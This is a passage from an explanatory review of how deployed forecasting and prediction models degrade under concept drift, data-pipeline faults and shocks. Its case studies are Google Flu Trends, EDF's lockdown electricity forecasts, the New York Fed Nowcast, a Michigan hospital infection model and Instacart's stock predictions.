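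The first reason has the most direct evidence. Cook and colleagues made separate estimates from single queries and found that those from "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures, while those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were far too low. This is concept drift, because the same number of pneumonia searches now corresponded to more flu. If extra visits to the doctor were the whole explanation, all three estimates should have been too low. But estimates from whole categories of queries were too low in all but one category, so a change in who went to the doctor may still explain part of the error.

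Google launched a revised model on September 24, 2009, about five months after the virus appeared. It used about 160 search queries instead of about 40, and queries about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures for the spring wave, but its training data included those figures. Live use that autumn was a fairer test. The revised model followed the second national wave closely, although Olson and colleagues found that it underestimated the total excess by about a quarter and put the peak in New York City three weeks too early.

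### Twice the true figure

The revised model failed in the other direction in the winter of 2012–13. Google's engineers describe the failure in Copeland, Romano and colleagues' *Google Disease Trends*. In the week starting January 13, 2013, the model estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. The engineers also calculated what other versions of the model would have estimated:

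| Week starting | CDC | Live model | Same model retrained on 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| December 30 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| January 6 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| January 13 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| January 20 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Elastic Net gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of queries that add little. It did best here, but the engineers chose it after seeing this season's data, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

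Copeland and colleagues say that the largest error before that season was 1.13 percentage points. This must refer to the revised model's estimates, including those it made afterwards for earlier dates, because the original model's error at the peak of the spring 2009 wave was at least 1.2 points.

The engineers blame news coverage, which they believe led worried but healthy people to search for the flu. Google already had software to remove sudden jumps in searches, but its designers expected a news story to affect searches for three to seven days, and searches in 2012–13 stayed high all season. There is some direct evidence that news can increase searches. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes a Google engineer as saying that the company saw more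 flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before.

Lazer and co-authors think news coverage can't be the main cause, because the model had been wrong for much longer. Between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2011–12 season they were more than 50% too high. They add that the model had coped with earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second argument is weak because both scares fell within the revised model's training data, so the engineers had picked queries that fitted the CDC's figures in those months.

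Their own explanation is that Google had changed its search service. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so a person who looked up the flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which may have led more of them to look up how to tell a cold from the flu. Each sick person could then make more searches than before, and the model would count the extra searches as more sick people.

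The timing fits, since the first change came two months before the long run of overestimates began. Lazer and co-authors also found that searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between a cold and the flu, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's list of queries, so they couldn't check whether it included these searches. They had no comparison group either. Google could have tested the idea by hiding the suggestions from a random sample of users and counting their searches.

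Over the five weeks in the table, the live model was too high by an average of 4.6 points and the retrained version by 2.4. So about half of the error came from using a model fitted in 2009, and retraining would have corrected for at least some of the changes to the search service in 2011 and 2012. The other half remained even with recent training data, which suggests that something was new that winter. News coverage is the obvious candidate, though Google also kept changing its service (its blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012).

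The two causes could also have multiplied each other. Suppose 100 people look up the flu and a suggestion leads 30 of them to make a second search that the model counts. If the news doubles the number to 200, the suggestion leads 60 of them to search again.

### Errors that the CDC's own figures could have corrected

Whatever the cause, Google could have noticed the problem early, because the CDC published the true figure every week. Lazer and co-authors found that a large error one week usually meant another the next, and that the errors varied with the season. In their comparison, Google's model estimated the current percentage with an average error of 0.49 points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's older figures and the time of year, and 0.23 for a combination of the two. Even CDC data that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's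 model.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, reached a similar result with time-stamped records of the CDC's figures, which better reflect what forecasters could have known at the time. They trained a model to correct each Google estimate using Google's and the CDC's numbers for the previous three weeks. This cut the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's own early figures, which are based on partial reports, so the searches contained useful information. Santillana and colleagues (2014) proposed going further, with a model that reselects its queries and refits every week as new CDC data arrive.

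Google did much less than this. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the company updated its models every year and would keep doing so. Two years later, Copeland and colleagues wrote that the US model had been updated only once since its launch, because it seemed to be working well. Google began using another revision on August 1, 2013. *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* mentions one more in 2014, and *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, says that Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

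Olson and colleagues note that other researchers fed Google's estimates into models that forecast the course of flu epidemics, and Copeland and colleagues say that health officials use flu forecasts to plan vaccine stocks. A doubled estimate could have distorted both the epidemic forecasts and the vaccine plans, though none of these studies measured whether it did.

### When every day became Saturday

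Electricity companies have to match production to demand closely, because they can store only a small part of what their customers use. The main French provider, Électricité de France (EDF), forecasts demand with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects. Simplified, the formula is

demand = weekday effect + b × demand yesterday + c × demand a week ago + curves for temperature and time of year + error

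Each weekday has its own value of b, because the change in demand from one day to the next depends on the day of the week. EDF's researchers fit 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day.

France began its first COVID-19 lockdown on March 17, 2020. Offices and factories closed, total electricity demand fell, and the pattern of demand over a Tuesday began to resemble a Saturday's. A model that uses recent demand as an input will lower its forecasts, but it will still apply the usual differences between days of the week. Suppose demand is normally 50 gigawatts on Sunday and 60 on Monday, so the model multiplies Sunday's figure by 1.2 to forecast Monday's. In lockdown, Sunday's demand is 45 and the model forecasts 54 for Monday, but demand is only 47 because offices are still shut. The model will repeat this error every Monday until someone changes the multiplier.

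Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured the damage and tested several remedies. All three worked at EDF. They trained a standard model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and replayed the months that followed. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand:

| Method | September 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
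|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter that adapts slowly | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Same filter, told of a break on March 16 | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error rose by a factor of 3.5 in the first month and then fell by about a third. EDF's operational models had errors of around 5% in the first weeks, and its experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

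The first remedy keeps the shape of each effect, such as the curve for temperature, but multiplies it by a number that can change over time. A Kalman filter updates these multipliers after each new observation. With a single effect of size f, it corrects the following share of the latest error:

P f² / (P f² + 1)

P is the filter's uncertainty about the multiplier, relative to the random noise in demand. Suppose f is 1, the forecast is 60 gigawatts and actual demand is 51. After years of stable data, P might be 0.01, so the filter corrects about 1% of the error and its next forecast is 59.9. If P is 1, it corrects half the error and the next forecast is 55.5.

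Obst and colleagues therefore raised P sharply at the start of the lockdown. This cut the slow filter's error in the first month from 4.81% to 2.79%. A version that could always adapt faster, but wasn't given the date of the break, had an error of 3.66%. The method requires someone to supply that date. This is easy when a government announces a lockdown, but Google's engineers had no such date for the slow change in flu searches.

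The second remedy, fine-tuning, starts from the old model and adjusts all its parameters in a few small steps to fit the new data. This changed almost nothing except the effects of recent demand. The multiplier linking Sunday's demand to Monday's fell and the one linking Friday's to Saturday's rose, as expected if the working week had disappeared.

Neither method can help on the first day, when there are no lockdown data to learn from. But Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand, scaled the resulting changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. Over March 16 and 17, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian changes, 3,005 with the standard model and 2,674 with the best Kalman filter. But because Italian demand recovered sooner, the model with the Italian changes had about twice the error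 of the standard model from mid-April.

The last step was to combine the forecasts, giving more weight to methods that had recently improved the combination. One method treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error was 6.09% in the first month, but adding it cut the combined forecast's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other methods mostly forecast too much demand and this one forecast too little, so their errors partly cancelled out. In the second period, including it slightly worsened the combined forecast.

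By that second period, the mixed forecast was almost as accurate as it had been before the pandemic. This is good evidence that a model can recover from a shock within weeks when true outcomes arrive every day. Live forecasts would probably have been somewhat less accurate, because Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts and designed their methods after seeing how demand had changed. They also compared a spring lockdown with earlier results from autumn and winter, so some of the difference in error could be seasonal.

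### The New York Fed's estimate of economic growth

The US government publishes its first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter ends. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 to estimate growth weekly before the official figure comes out. The model assumes that a few hidden factors, such as the general state of the economy, drive many published statistics at once.

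Each time an agency releases a statistic, the model compares it with the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that retail sales will rise 0.4%, but they fall 0.6%. The surprise is −1 percentage point, and if retail sales have a weight of 0.2, the estimate of growth falls by 0.2 percentage points.

This works well when the surprises are of a familiar size. In April 2020 US employers cut about 20 million jobs. If a surprise of 100,000 jobs normally moves the growth estimate by 0.1 points, a surprise of 20 million moves it by 20 points, but nobody had evidence that the same weight applied to a surprise 200 times as large.

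Extreme months also distort the model the next time it is refitted. Suppose a statistic usually deviates from its average by 1 unit, but deviates by 100 in one pandemic month out of 180. That month accounts for 98% of the total squared deviation, so a model that minimises squared error would mostly be fitted to that month. The original Nowcast trained on the most recent 15 years of data, so the spring of 2020 would have stayed in its training data until 2035.

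The New York Fed suspended the Nowcast in September 2021. investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021) quotes a statement in which the bank blamed pandemic uncertainty and the resulting volatility in the data. The outlet guesses, without giving evidence, that the bank stopped because the next estimate would have been much lower than the last one of 3.8%. If that last estimate was for the third quarter, as the date suggests, it was too high, since the government's first figure was 2.0%.

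The Nowcast returned on September 8, 2023, when Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, introduced a new version. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe what had changed:

- The model can now raise its estimate of how volatile the economy is, so that it reacts less to each surprise in turbulent times.
- It can treat a single month as an outlier and scale the expected size of that month's shocks by a factor of 2 to 5.
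- A separate "COVID" factor absorbs movements that many statistics shared between March and September 2020 and is zero at all other times.
- The hidden factors can influence one another with a delay, and a slowly changing trend represents long-run growth.
- The training data go back to 1985, and each estimate comes with a range of probable values.

To test the new version, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the estimates it would have made each week with the data then available. Growth rates are annual, as is usual for the United States:

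| Quarter | Last estimate before release | First official figure | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q1 | 0.6% | −4.8% | +5.4 |
| 2020 Q2 | −36.4% | −32.9% | −3.5 |
| 2020 Q3 | 24.9% | 33.1% | −8.2 |
| 2020 Q4 | 3.4% | 4.0% | −0.6 |
| 2021 Q1 | 5.2% | 6.4% | −1.2 |
| 2021 Q2 | 2.8% | 6.5% | −3.7 |
| 2021 Q3 | 3.3% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| 2021 Q4 | 3.2% | 6.9% | −3.7 |
| 2022 Q1 | 4.1% | −1.4% | +5.5 |
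| 2022 Q2 | 1.9% | −0.9% | +2.8 |
| 2022 Q3 | 0.5% | 2.6% | −2.1 |
| 2022 Q4 | 1.0% | 2.9% | −1.9 |
| 2023 Q1 | 1.9% | 1.1% | +0.8 |

The growth estimate for the second quarter of 2020 swung widely before reaching a final value that looks respectable given the size of the collapse. It was −16.4% in mid-April, fell to −143.1% in early May when the employment figures came out, and then rose again. A rate of −143.1% is impossible because an economy can't shrink by more than 100%.

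The model's uncertainty range also did not reflect how unreliable its estimates had become. The range for that quarter, which should contain the true figure 68% of the time, was never more than about 6.5 points wide, but the estimate in early May was 110 points from the official figure. Almuzara and colleagues are generous in saying that the episode shows the model's flexibility.

The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight. Its first sign of recession came on April 1, 2020, when the COVID factor switched on. No forecaster had such a factor on that date, let alone one set to switch off in September.

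Before the pandemic, the new version was only slightly better than the old one, with a mean squared error of 1.3 compared with 1.5 for the last estimate in each quarter. Almuzara and colleagues give no errors for the old version after 2019, so readers can't tell from their paper how much the new features would have helped. After the shock, the new version's mean squared error rose to 7.7 for the quarters from late 2020 to early 2023, and in the first half of 2022 the model estimated growth when the official figures showed a decline. Although it used 35 data series, it did little better over the whole period than a constant forecast of 2% every quarter, which would have had a mean squared error of 9.0.

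The New York Fed has kept the new version running, and its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page lists a Staff Nowcast dated August 7, 2026.

### How soon the truth arrived and how soon the models recovered

| System and shock | Wait for the true figure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| French electricity, March 2020 | A day | Error close to normal from mid-April in a backtest |
| Google Flu Trends, spring 2009 | One to two weeks | Revised model after about five months |
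| Google Flu Trends, from August 2011 | One to two weeks | Revised model after two years |
| Staff Nowcast, March 2020 | Up to five months | Suspended after 18 months, new model after three and a half years |

The sooner a system's labels arrived, the sooner it recovered, but the wait for labels explains only part of the difference. Google's delay came from its decision not to refit its model. It had about 100 weekly figures from the CDC by the time it replaced the model in August 2013, and the studies of lagged CDC data show that a few weeks' worth would have been enough to remove much of the error.

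The New York Fed had far less data to learn from. Between the start of the pandemic and the suspension, the government published first estimates of growth for only six quarters, and three of those covered an economic collapse and rebound unlike anything else in the data. The government also revises its figures. It first reported that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later changed this to 6.3%. A model refitted on the first figure would have learned from a label that was wrong by more than two percentage points.

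## Measurements of faults in data pipelines

Hospital models often do worse in live use than in testing, and researchers have mostly blamed changes in patients and treatment. But a live model also gets its data by a different route from the one used in testing, and delays and faults on that route can make the model less accurate even if patients and treatment stay the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the data route separately from the effect of changes in patients and treatment.

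The University of Michigan's infection model predicts whether patients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection during their hospital stay. The bacterium causes severe diarrhoea. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. From July 10, 2020 to June 30, 2021 it scored patients every day, but only the researchers saw the scores, so they could not have affected patients' outcomes.

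### The same year, extracted twice

The training data came from a research database. Every night, software copies patient records from the hospital's main system, and the data are then restructured twice and arrive a day to a week later. That is too late for a daily prediction, so the team built a faster route that delivers medications, vital signs and patient locations within eight hours, the length of a nursing shift.

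*An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty at other hospitals. One model needed each patient's latest prescription, but the data warehouse did not have it in time, so doctors had to type it into a form. For another model, the team found about ten variables for blood pressure and two systems that recorded where a patient was.

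When the Michigan trial ended, Ötles and colleagues went back to the research database and extracted the same patients and the same year again. This gave them three sets of results:

| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The top two rows use the same route in different years, and the bottom two use different routes in the same year. The total loss is therefore the sum of two parts:

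gap = time part + infrastructure part

AUROC fell by 0.011 overall. The model ranked patients slightly better in the new year, which raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.783 (a time part of −0.005), but the live data lowered it to 0.767 (an infrastructure part of 0.016).

The Brier score gives the opposite result. Lower scores are better, and the score rose by 0.026, from 0.163 to 0.189. Of that rise, 0.023 came with the new year and only 0.003 with the live data. Infrastructure is therefore the main source of the performance gap only for AUROC, although the paper's abstract describes it as the primary source of the gap.

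Ötles and colleagues call the calibration "fair", but the model's probabilities were far too high. Only 0.7% of patients in the live year developed the infection, so a forecast of 0.7% for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.007, much better than the model's. The researchers used each patient's highest risk score during the stay, and a Brier score of 0.163 means that these were typically around 0.40 for patients who never got infected. By 2020–21 they were around 0.43. At a threshold chosen on 2018–19 data, one in 28 flagged patients developed the infection in 2019–20, compared with one in 38 in live use.

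### How firm the split is

The AUROC gap of 0.011 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero, so the model may not have become worse at ranking patients. With 157 infections in one year and 188 in the other, there are too few to establish a difference this small. The paper reports that the infrastructure part of the gap isn't statistically significant either.

That second finding may be too pessimistic. The paper describes calculating the intervals for its gaps by drawing random samples from each dataset independently. This is right for two different years, but the two versions of 2020–21 contain the same patients. A sample with many patients who are hard to judge should lower both AUROCs, so the difference between them should change little. Independent sampling gives the infrastructure part a margin of about ±0.044. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9 across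 samples, the margin would be about ±0.014, just small enough for the interval to exclude zero.

The split also depends on the order of the comparison. There are no live data from 2019–20, so Ötles and colleagues could measure the effect of time only through the research database. Suppose the hospital opens a new ward and the live route garbles its location code. The new ward and the faulty route would together cause the loss, but the formula would attribute all of it to infrastructure.

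A more basic difficulty is that the research database includes some changes and additions made after the time of prediction. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, and a flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic at 9 a.m. and cancels it at noon. A prediction made at 10 a.m. has to use the order, but a researcher who extracts that day's data a month later may not find it. The AUROC of 0.783 may therefore rely partly on information that nobody had at the time. If so, even a perfect live route couldn't have matched it.

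The two problems need different repairs. The live and research routes processed the same location codes differently, which engineers can fix by using the same program for both. For medications, the team used the record of a nurse giving the drug instead of the doctor's order. That record arrives later but is less likely to change.

### Which data did the damage

To find the source of the loss, Ötles and colleagues took the live data up to December 21, 2020 and replaced one group of features at a time with the version from the research database. The model's AUROC on the unaltered live data was 0.769. These are some of the results:

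| Features replaced | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications in the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications during this stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The biggest improvement came from patients' past medications, which is surprising because these ought to be the same in both versions. They could differ because the research database was up to a week behind, so the live route had to fill in the most recent days from another source. It also had to identify which earlier visits were hospital stays from codes that staff may change afterwards.

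The changes don't sum to the infrastructure part, because the features interact and the test covered only about half the year. The smallest changes could easily be due to chance. Still, the test was a better guide to harm than counting mismatches, because many mismatches involve features with hardly any weight in the model. In a direct comparison of the two versions, 77% of the features differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

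The live route also produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days, because of a fault in the feed of hospital admissions between mid-December and February. These were under 3% of days, but the effects were concentrated in a few patients. For 46 stays, the highest live score differed from the highest research score by more than 0.5, and 41 of those stays included many of the failed days. The feature test ended just as the fault began, so it provides almost no evidence about the fault.

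### Better rankings in the pandemic year

Ötles and colleagues suggest that stricter hygiene during the pandemic may explain why the model did slightly better in 2020–21 on research data. It may have stopped patients from infecting one another. The official rules for deciding who caught the infection in hospital are imperfect, and some patients who count as hospital cases bring the bacterium with them or have had it before. If fewer people caught it on the ward, these patients would make up more of the cases. They are also easier to predict, because the model has to identify only who is vulnerable, not who will be exposed. The new mix of patients alone would therefore raise the AUROC, just as a change in mix may have affected it at Southampton.

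The explanation is a hypothesis, and testing it would require knowing where each patient picked up the bacterium. The improvement of 0.005 could also easily be due to chance. Month by month, the model generally did better during the pandemic than before it, except in April 2020, when there were few cases. Comparing the two full years is a poor way to compare performance before and during the pandemic, because 2019–20 ran until the end of June and so included the first wave.

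Some of the effect attributed to time may come from changes in hospital records rather than from changes in the patients. The hospital set up new units for people with COVID-19, and the model has 932 location features, 30 of which changed significantly between the two years. A patient with the same illness and the same treatment could have different inputs because she was in a newly named unit. The live and research data both contain the new name, so the method counts its effect as time. It would do the same with any other change made to the records before they reach either route.

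### New codes for the same illness

US hospitals made their largest planned change of this kind in October 2015, when they moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). The code for type 2 diabetes without complications changed from 250.00 to E11.9. New records would no longer contain the old code that a model had been trained on, even though patients' health had not changed.

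Suppose 30% of patients have diabetes, and the risk of returning to hospital is 20% for them and 10% for everyone else. A model with a feature for the ICD-9 diabetes code 250.00 predicts these risks correctly, for an average of 13%. After the switch to ICD-10, that code no longer appears in new records, so the model predicts 10% for everyone. Its AUROC falls from 0.59 to 0.5, and its average prediction is too low, since 13% of patients still return.

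Diabetes seems to have vanished from the records, which would be covariate shift. Among patients without code 250.00, the share who return has risen from 10% to 13%, which would be concept drift. Both apparent changes disappear if the analyst groups the two codes under "type 2 diabetes".

Real translations are harder because ICD-10 has far more codes and often distinguishes the left side of the body from the right, so one old code can split into many. Doctors and billing staff may also describe illnesses differently when the new codes require more detail, and a translation table can't correct for that.

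The Michigan model has features for codes from both editions, and it was trained on data from 2013 to 2017, which covers the switch between them. The switch was well in the past by the time of the live trial, and only one of the model's 983 features for past diagnoses differed significantly between the two years. A model trained only on records up to 2014 would have been far more vulnerable to the switch, as were the models that Yao and colleagues tested on two hospital tasks.

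A hospital could measure the effect of the switch by having coders enter the same few hundred stays under both editions, although the work would be slow and expensive. Any difference between a model's predictions on the two versions would come from the coding, just as any difference between the Michigan routes came from the data supply.

Replacing a hospital's record system can cause similar trouble with every kind of feature. Suppose the old system has one field for blood pressure and the new one has ten, as Poddar and colleagues found in the hospital data they worked with. If engineers connect the model only to the readings from patients lying down, the average blood pressure it receives for the ward could change overnight. Combining the ten fields into one would make the model less sensitive to the change, but would lose any useful differences between them. Ötles and colleagues cite a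 2018 paper by Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, *Rethinking clinical prediction*, whose full title includes the claim that machine learning must consider the year of care and how researchers combine features.

Researchers can estimate the effect of a new record system by comparing hospitals that have switched with those that haven't yet, because hospitals replace their systems on different dates. They can't do this within the US for the change to ICD-10 codes, because all US hospitals made it at the same time.

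### Fifteen years of outages at Google

Hospital studies can measure how much harm a fault did, but they cover too few faults to show which kinds are common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) looked at almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They asked whether each outage was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed (its work was spread over many computers). Most outages were not specific to machine learning, and the pipeline's distributed design was the more important factor.

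Two later accounts attribute a minority of the failures to machine learning. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, says that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 37.5% that did. McGlohon, a Google engineer, classes 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems" in *Demystifying ML in Production*. The two accounts may use different criteria, since a failure can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it. A single failure could also belong to both of McGlohon's groups, so the remaining share isn't necessarily 30%.

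These figures classify outages by cause, so they don't mean that most outages left the predictions unharmed. Huyen's examples include scheduler errors and a program that joins data from different sources incorrectly. An ordinary software bug might match Monday's prices to Tuesday's sales, and the model will then learn a false relation between price and demand at the next refit.

An outage can also stop new models from reaching users. McGlohon describes how predictions then get worse until someone notices or users lose trust. A model that engineers normally refit every day goes without refitting, and the effect can last well beyond the repair. Suppose the pipeline stops for three days and can then process 1.25 days of data each day. It clears only a quarter of a day of backlog each day, so it needs 12 days to catch up. If a shock arrives in that time, data about it will reach the model late.

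For comparison, Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of incident reports from across the company between 2010 and 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of outages, changes to settings 31%, changes in user behaviour 9% and processing pipelines 6%. Google's own changes therefore triggered about two-thirds of the outages. Many of the services may not have involved prediction, but the figures are a good reason to check recent releases before blaming a change in user behaviour.

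All of these counts leave out faults that nobody noticed. A field that is wrong for a tenth of customers might never lead to an incident report, while an outage such as Cloudflare's in 2025 is hard to miss. The counts also give an hour without predictions the same weight as a month of bad ones. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) addresses accuracy more directly, saying that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, a shortage of computing resources or wrong settings. Underwood had led Google's work on such failures for over a decade, but gave no counts in the talk to support this judgement.

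### Separating a fault from a change in the world

Huyen describes a company that hired consultants to build a model for restocking groceries. The model worked well at first, but a year later it consistently overestimated demand for some items and underestimated it for others. The company corrected the forecasts by hand for a while, then abandoned the model. Huyen attributes the errors to the model decaying over time, which may be right, but a fault in the data could explain them just as well. She also warns that many apparent shifts on monitoring screens come from internal errors, such as bugs in the pipeline, missing values filled in incorrectly or the wrong version of a model.

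A data fault is easy to confuse with a real change. Suppose half of a grocer's products have a 20% discount and sell 140 units a day each, while the rest sell 100 each at full price. Then half of the discounts stop reaching the forecasting system, which fills in zero. The average recorded discount falls from 10% to 5%, as if the grocer had cut back on promotions. Average sales of products recorded at full price rise from 100 to about 113, because some of them are really discounted. An analyst might conclude that shoppers have become less sensitive to price, and refitting the model on this data would build that mistake into it.

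To settle the matter, the analyst needs a second record of the same cases, because a fault would affect all of the data already recorded. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes how Google logs samples of the data that its live models receive and uses software to match them to the training data by a shared key. The grocer could use the product, store and date as the key and compare each discount the model received with the one on the customer's receipt. If the model received zero and the receipt shows 20%, the fault is in the pipeline. If the two agree everywhere, the grocer probably did cut back on promotions.

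Matching misses an error made before either copy was recorded, as with a changed diagnosis code. If a cashier enters the wrong price, the same wrong price will appear on the receipt and in the model's data. The analyst then has to check the shelf, read the patient's chart or hold a thermometer next to the sensor. Matching can also raise false alarms if someone has corrected one copy since the prediction. Ötles and colleagues therefore want hospital databases to keep a record of what they contained at every moment, as Netflix does for its own models.

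People can also make the opposite mistake and suspect the model when the world has changed. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) tells a teaching story about an online yarn shop that gets complaints about odd search results while its revenue falls. The engineers find that the settings haven't changed, the model has trained on new data, and the training and live inputs agree. They then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Warm weather has moved demand to lighter yarns, and the shop's best supplier has run out of them, so the model can't recommend what customers want.

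The order of the checks matters because comparing two dates is informative only if the pipeline recorded both in the same way. A comparison across four weeks is also hard to interpret for a shop with seasonal demand. Searches from the same week a year earlier would have shown whether customers always switch to lighter yarn in spring or whether this year's warm spell had made them switch earlier.

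## Reports by companies and surveys of practitioners

Outsiders can rarely check a company's live data against another record, so the best evidence about most commercial models is what the companies publish. Companies often leave out the figures needed to tell a bad prediction from a bad decision or an ordinary software fault.

### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart's customers order groceries in an app, and workers called shoppers collect the items from supermarkets. Ordering an item does not reserve it, so a model estimates the chance that a shopper will find each one. In March 2020 customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese, and shoppers often found that items listed in the app were no longer on the shelf.

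Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that one of Instacart's metrics fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March and had recovered to about 85% by June 9. The metric could be the found rate, which is the share of ordered items that shoppers find, or the share of the model's predictions that were right, because Vanian connects it first with one and later with the other.

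The share of ordered items that shoppers find can be very different from the accuracy of the model's predictions. Suppose customers order 100 items and shoppers find 61. The model was badly wrong if it gave each item a 93% chance of being found, but exactly right if it had already lowered its estimate to 61% and customers ordered anyway because they needed toilet paper.

Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, supports the first reading. Schaaf describes a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. A 30% drop from 93% leaves 65%, which is close enough to 61% that Vanian's figure was probably the found rate. The two accounts also differ in other details:

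| | Vanian | Instacart |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | Mid-March | Beginning of March |
| History used before | Several weeks | 30 days |
| History used after | Up to ten days | One week, sometimes three days |
| Scoring before | Every three hours | Half as often as after |
| Scoring after | Every hour | Every hour |

The company may have changed its settings more than once that spring. Vanian also writes about training data, while Schaaf talks about how far back the model "looked", which could mean the period its features cover.

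Suppose a store had toilet paper on 27 of the last 30 days but ran out three days ago. It was in stock on 90% of days over the full 30, 70% over the last ten and 0% over the last three. The shortest window gives the best answer here, but shorter windows usually give noisier estimates, especially for rarely bought items. If shoppers look for a product once every ten days, a 30-day window contains about three reports, and most three-day windows contain none.

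Hourly scoring shortens the wait before the model applies its existing rule to the latest inputs, but changing the rule requires retraining. If an item sells out at a random moment, the average wait for the next score is 1.5 hours with three-hourly scoring and half an hour with hourly scoring. But Instacart later disclosed that, in its older system, reports also took several hours to get from the source to the model's output. If that took four hours, hourly scoring would cut the average total wait only from 5.5 hours to 4.5.

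In the same weeks, Instacart also retuned the model's settings, let retailers submit their purchase limits per customer, and filtered out-of-stock items from search results. Stores also had three months to restock. Neither account compares the new model with the old one in the same stores and weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the recovery from 61% to 85% came from better predictions. If the metric was the found rate, hiding out-of-stock items could have raised it even with the old model.

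### Moving the threshold before retraining

Instacart's app treats an item as available only if the model's score is above a threshold. The company describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between selection (the number of items on display) and the found rate. After a sudden change, the old threshold no longer gives the right balance, and the model needs many new observations before it adapts. Engineers can move the threshold in the meantime.

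Suppose a store's items fall into three groups of 100, and customers order every displayed item equally often:

| Model's score | Items on the shelf before the shock | Items on the shelf during the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 20 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the app displays the top two groups, and the shock cuts the found rate from 87.5% to 65%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the found rate back to 80% without retraining, but the app hides another 100 items, 50 of which are on the shelf.

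Raising the threshold works only because the model still ranks the groups correctly. If it still gave toilet paper a score of 0.95 because the shelves had been full for years, a higher threshold would hide other items and leave the toilet paper on display. Instacart eased this problem by allowing different thresholds for different retailers, locations and product categories. Hiding items can also distort later data. Customers can't order hidden items, so fewer shoppers report on them, and the model's scores may be slow to rise when the items are back in stock.

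Instacart's later model no longer depends on one choice of window. It has three parts:

- The general part estimates an item's usual availability from the past 7 to 180 days. If one store has too few reports, it adds data from a wider area, a longer period or similar items until it has enough.
- The trending part estimates how far the past half day to 30 days has departed from that usual level.
- The real-time part uses the latest report from a shopper or retailer.

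Instacart limits real-time scoring to items with a report from the last ten hours, which make up only about 1% of all items. It says that the new model did better in a live experiment and that it cut computing costs by about 80% by scoring rarely bought items less often. But it doesn't give accuracy figures or say how the model would have done in the spring of 2020.

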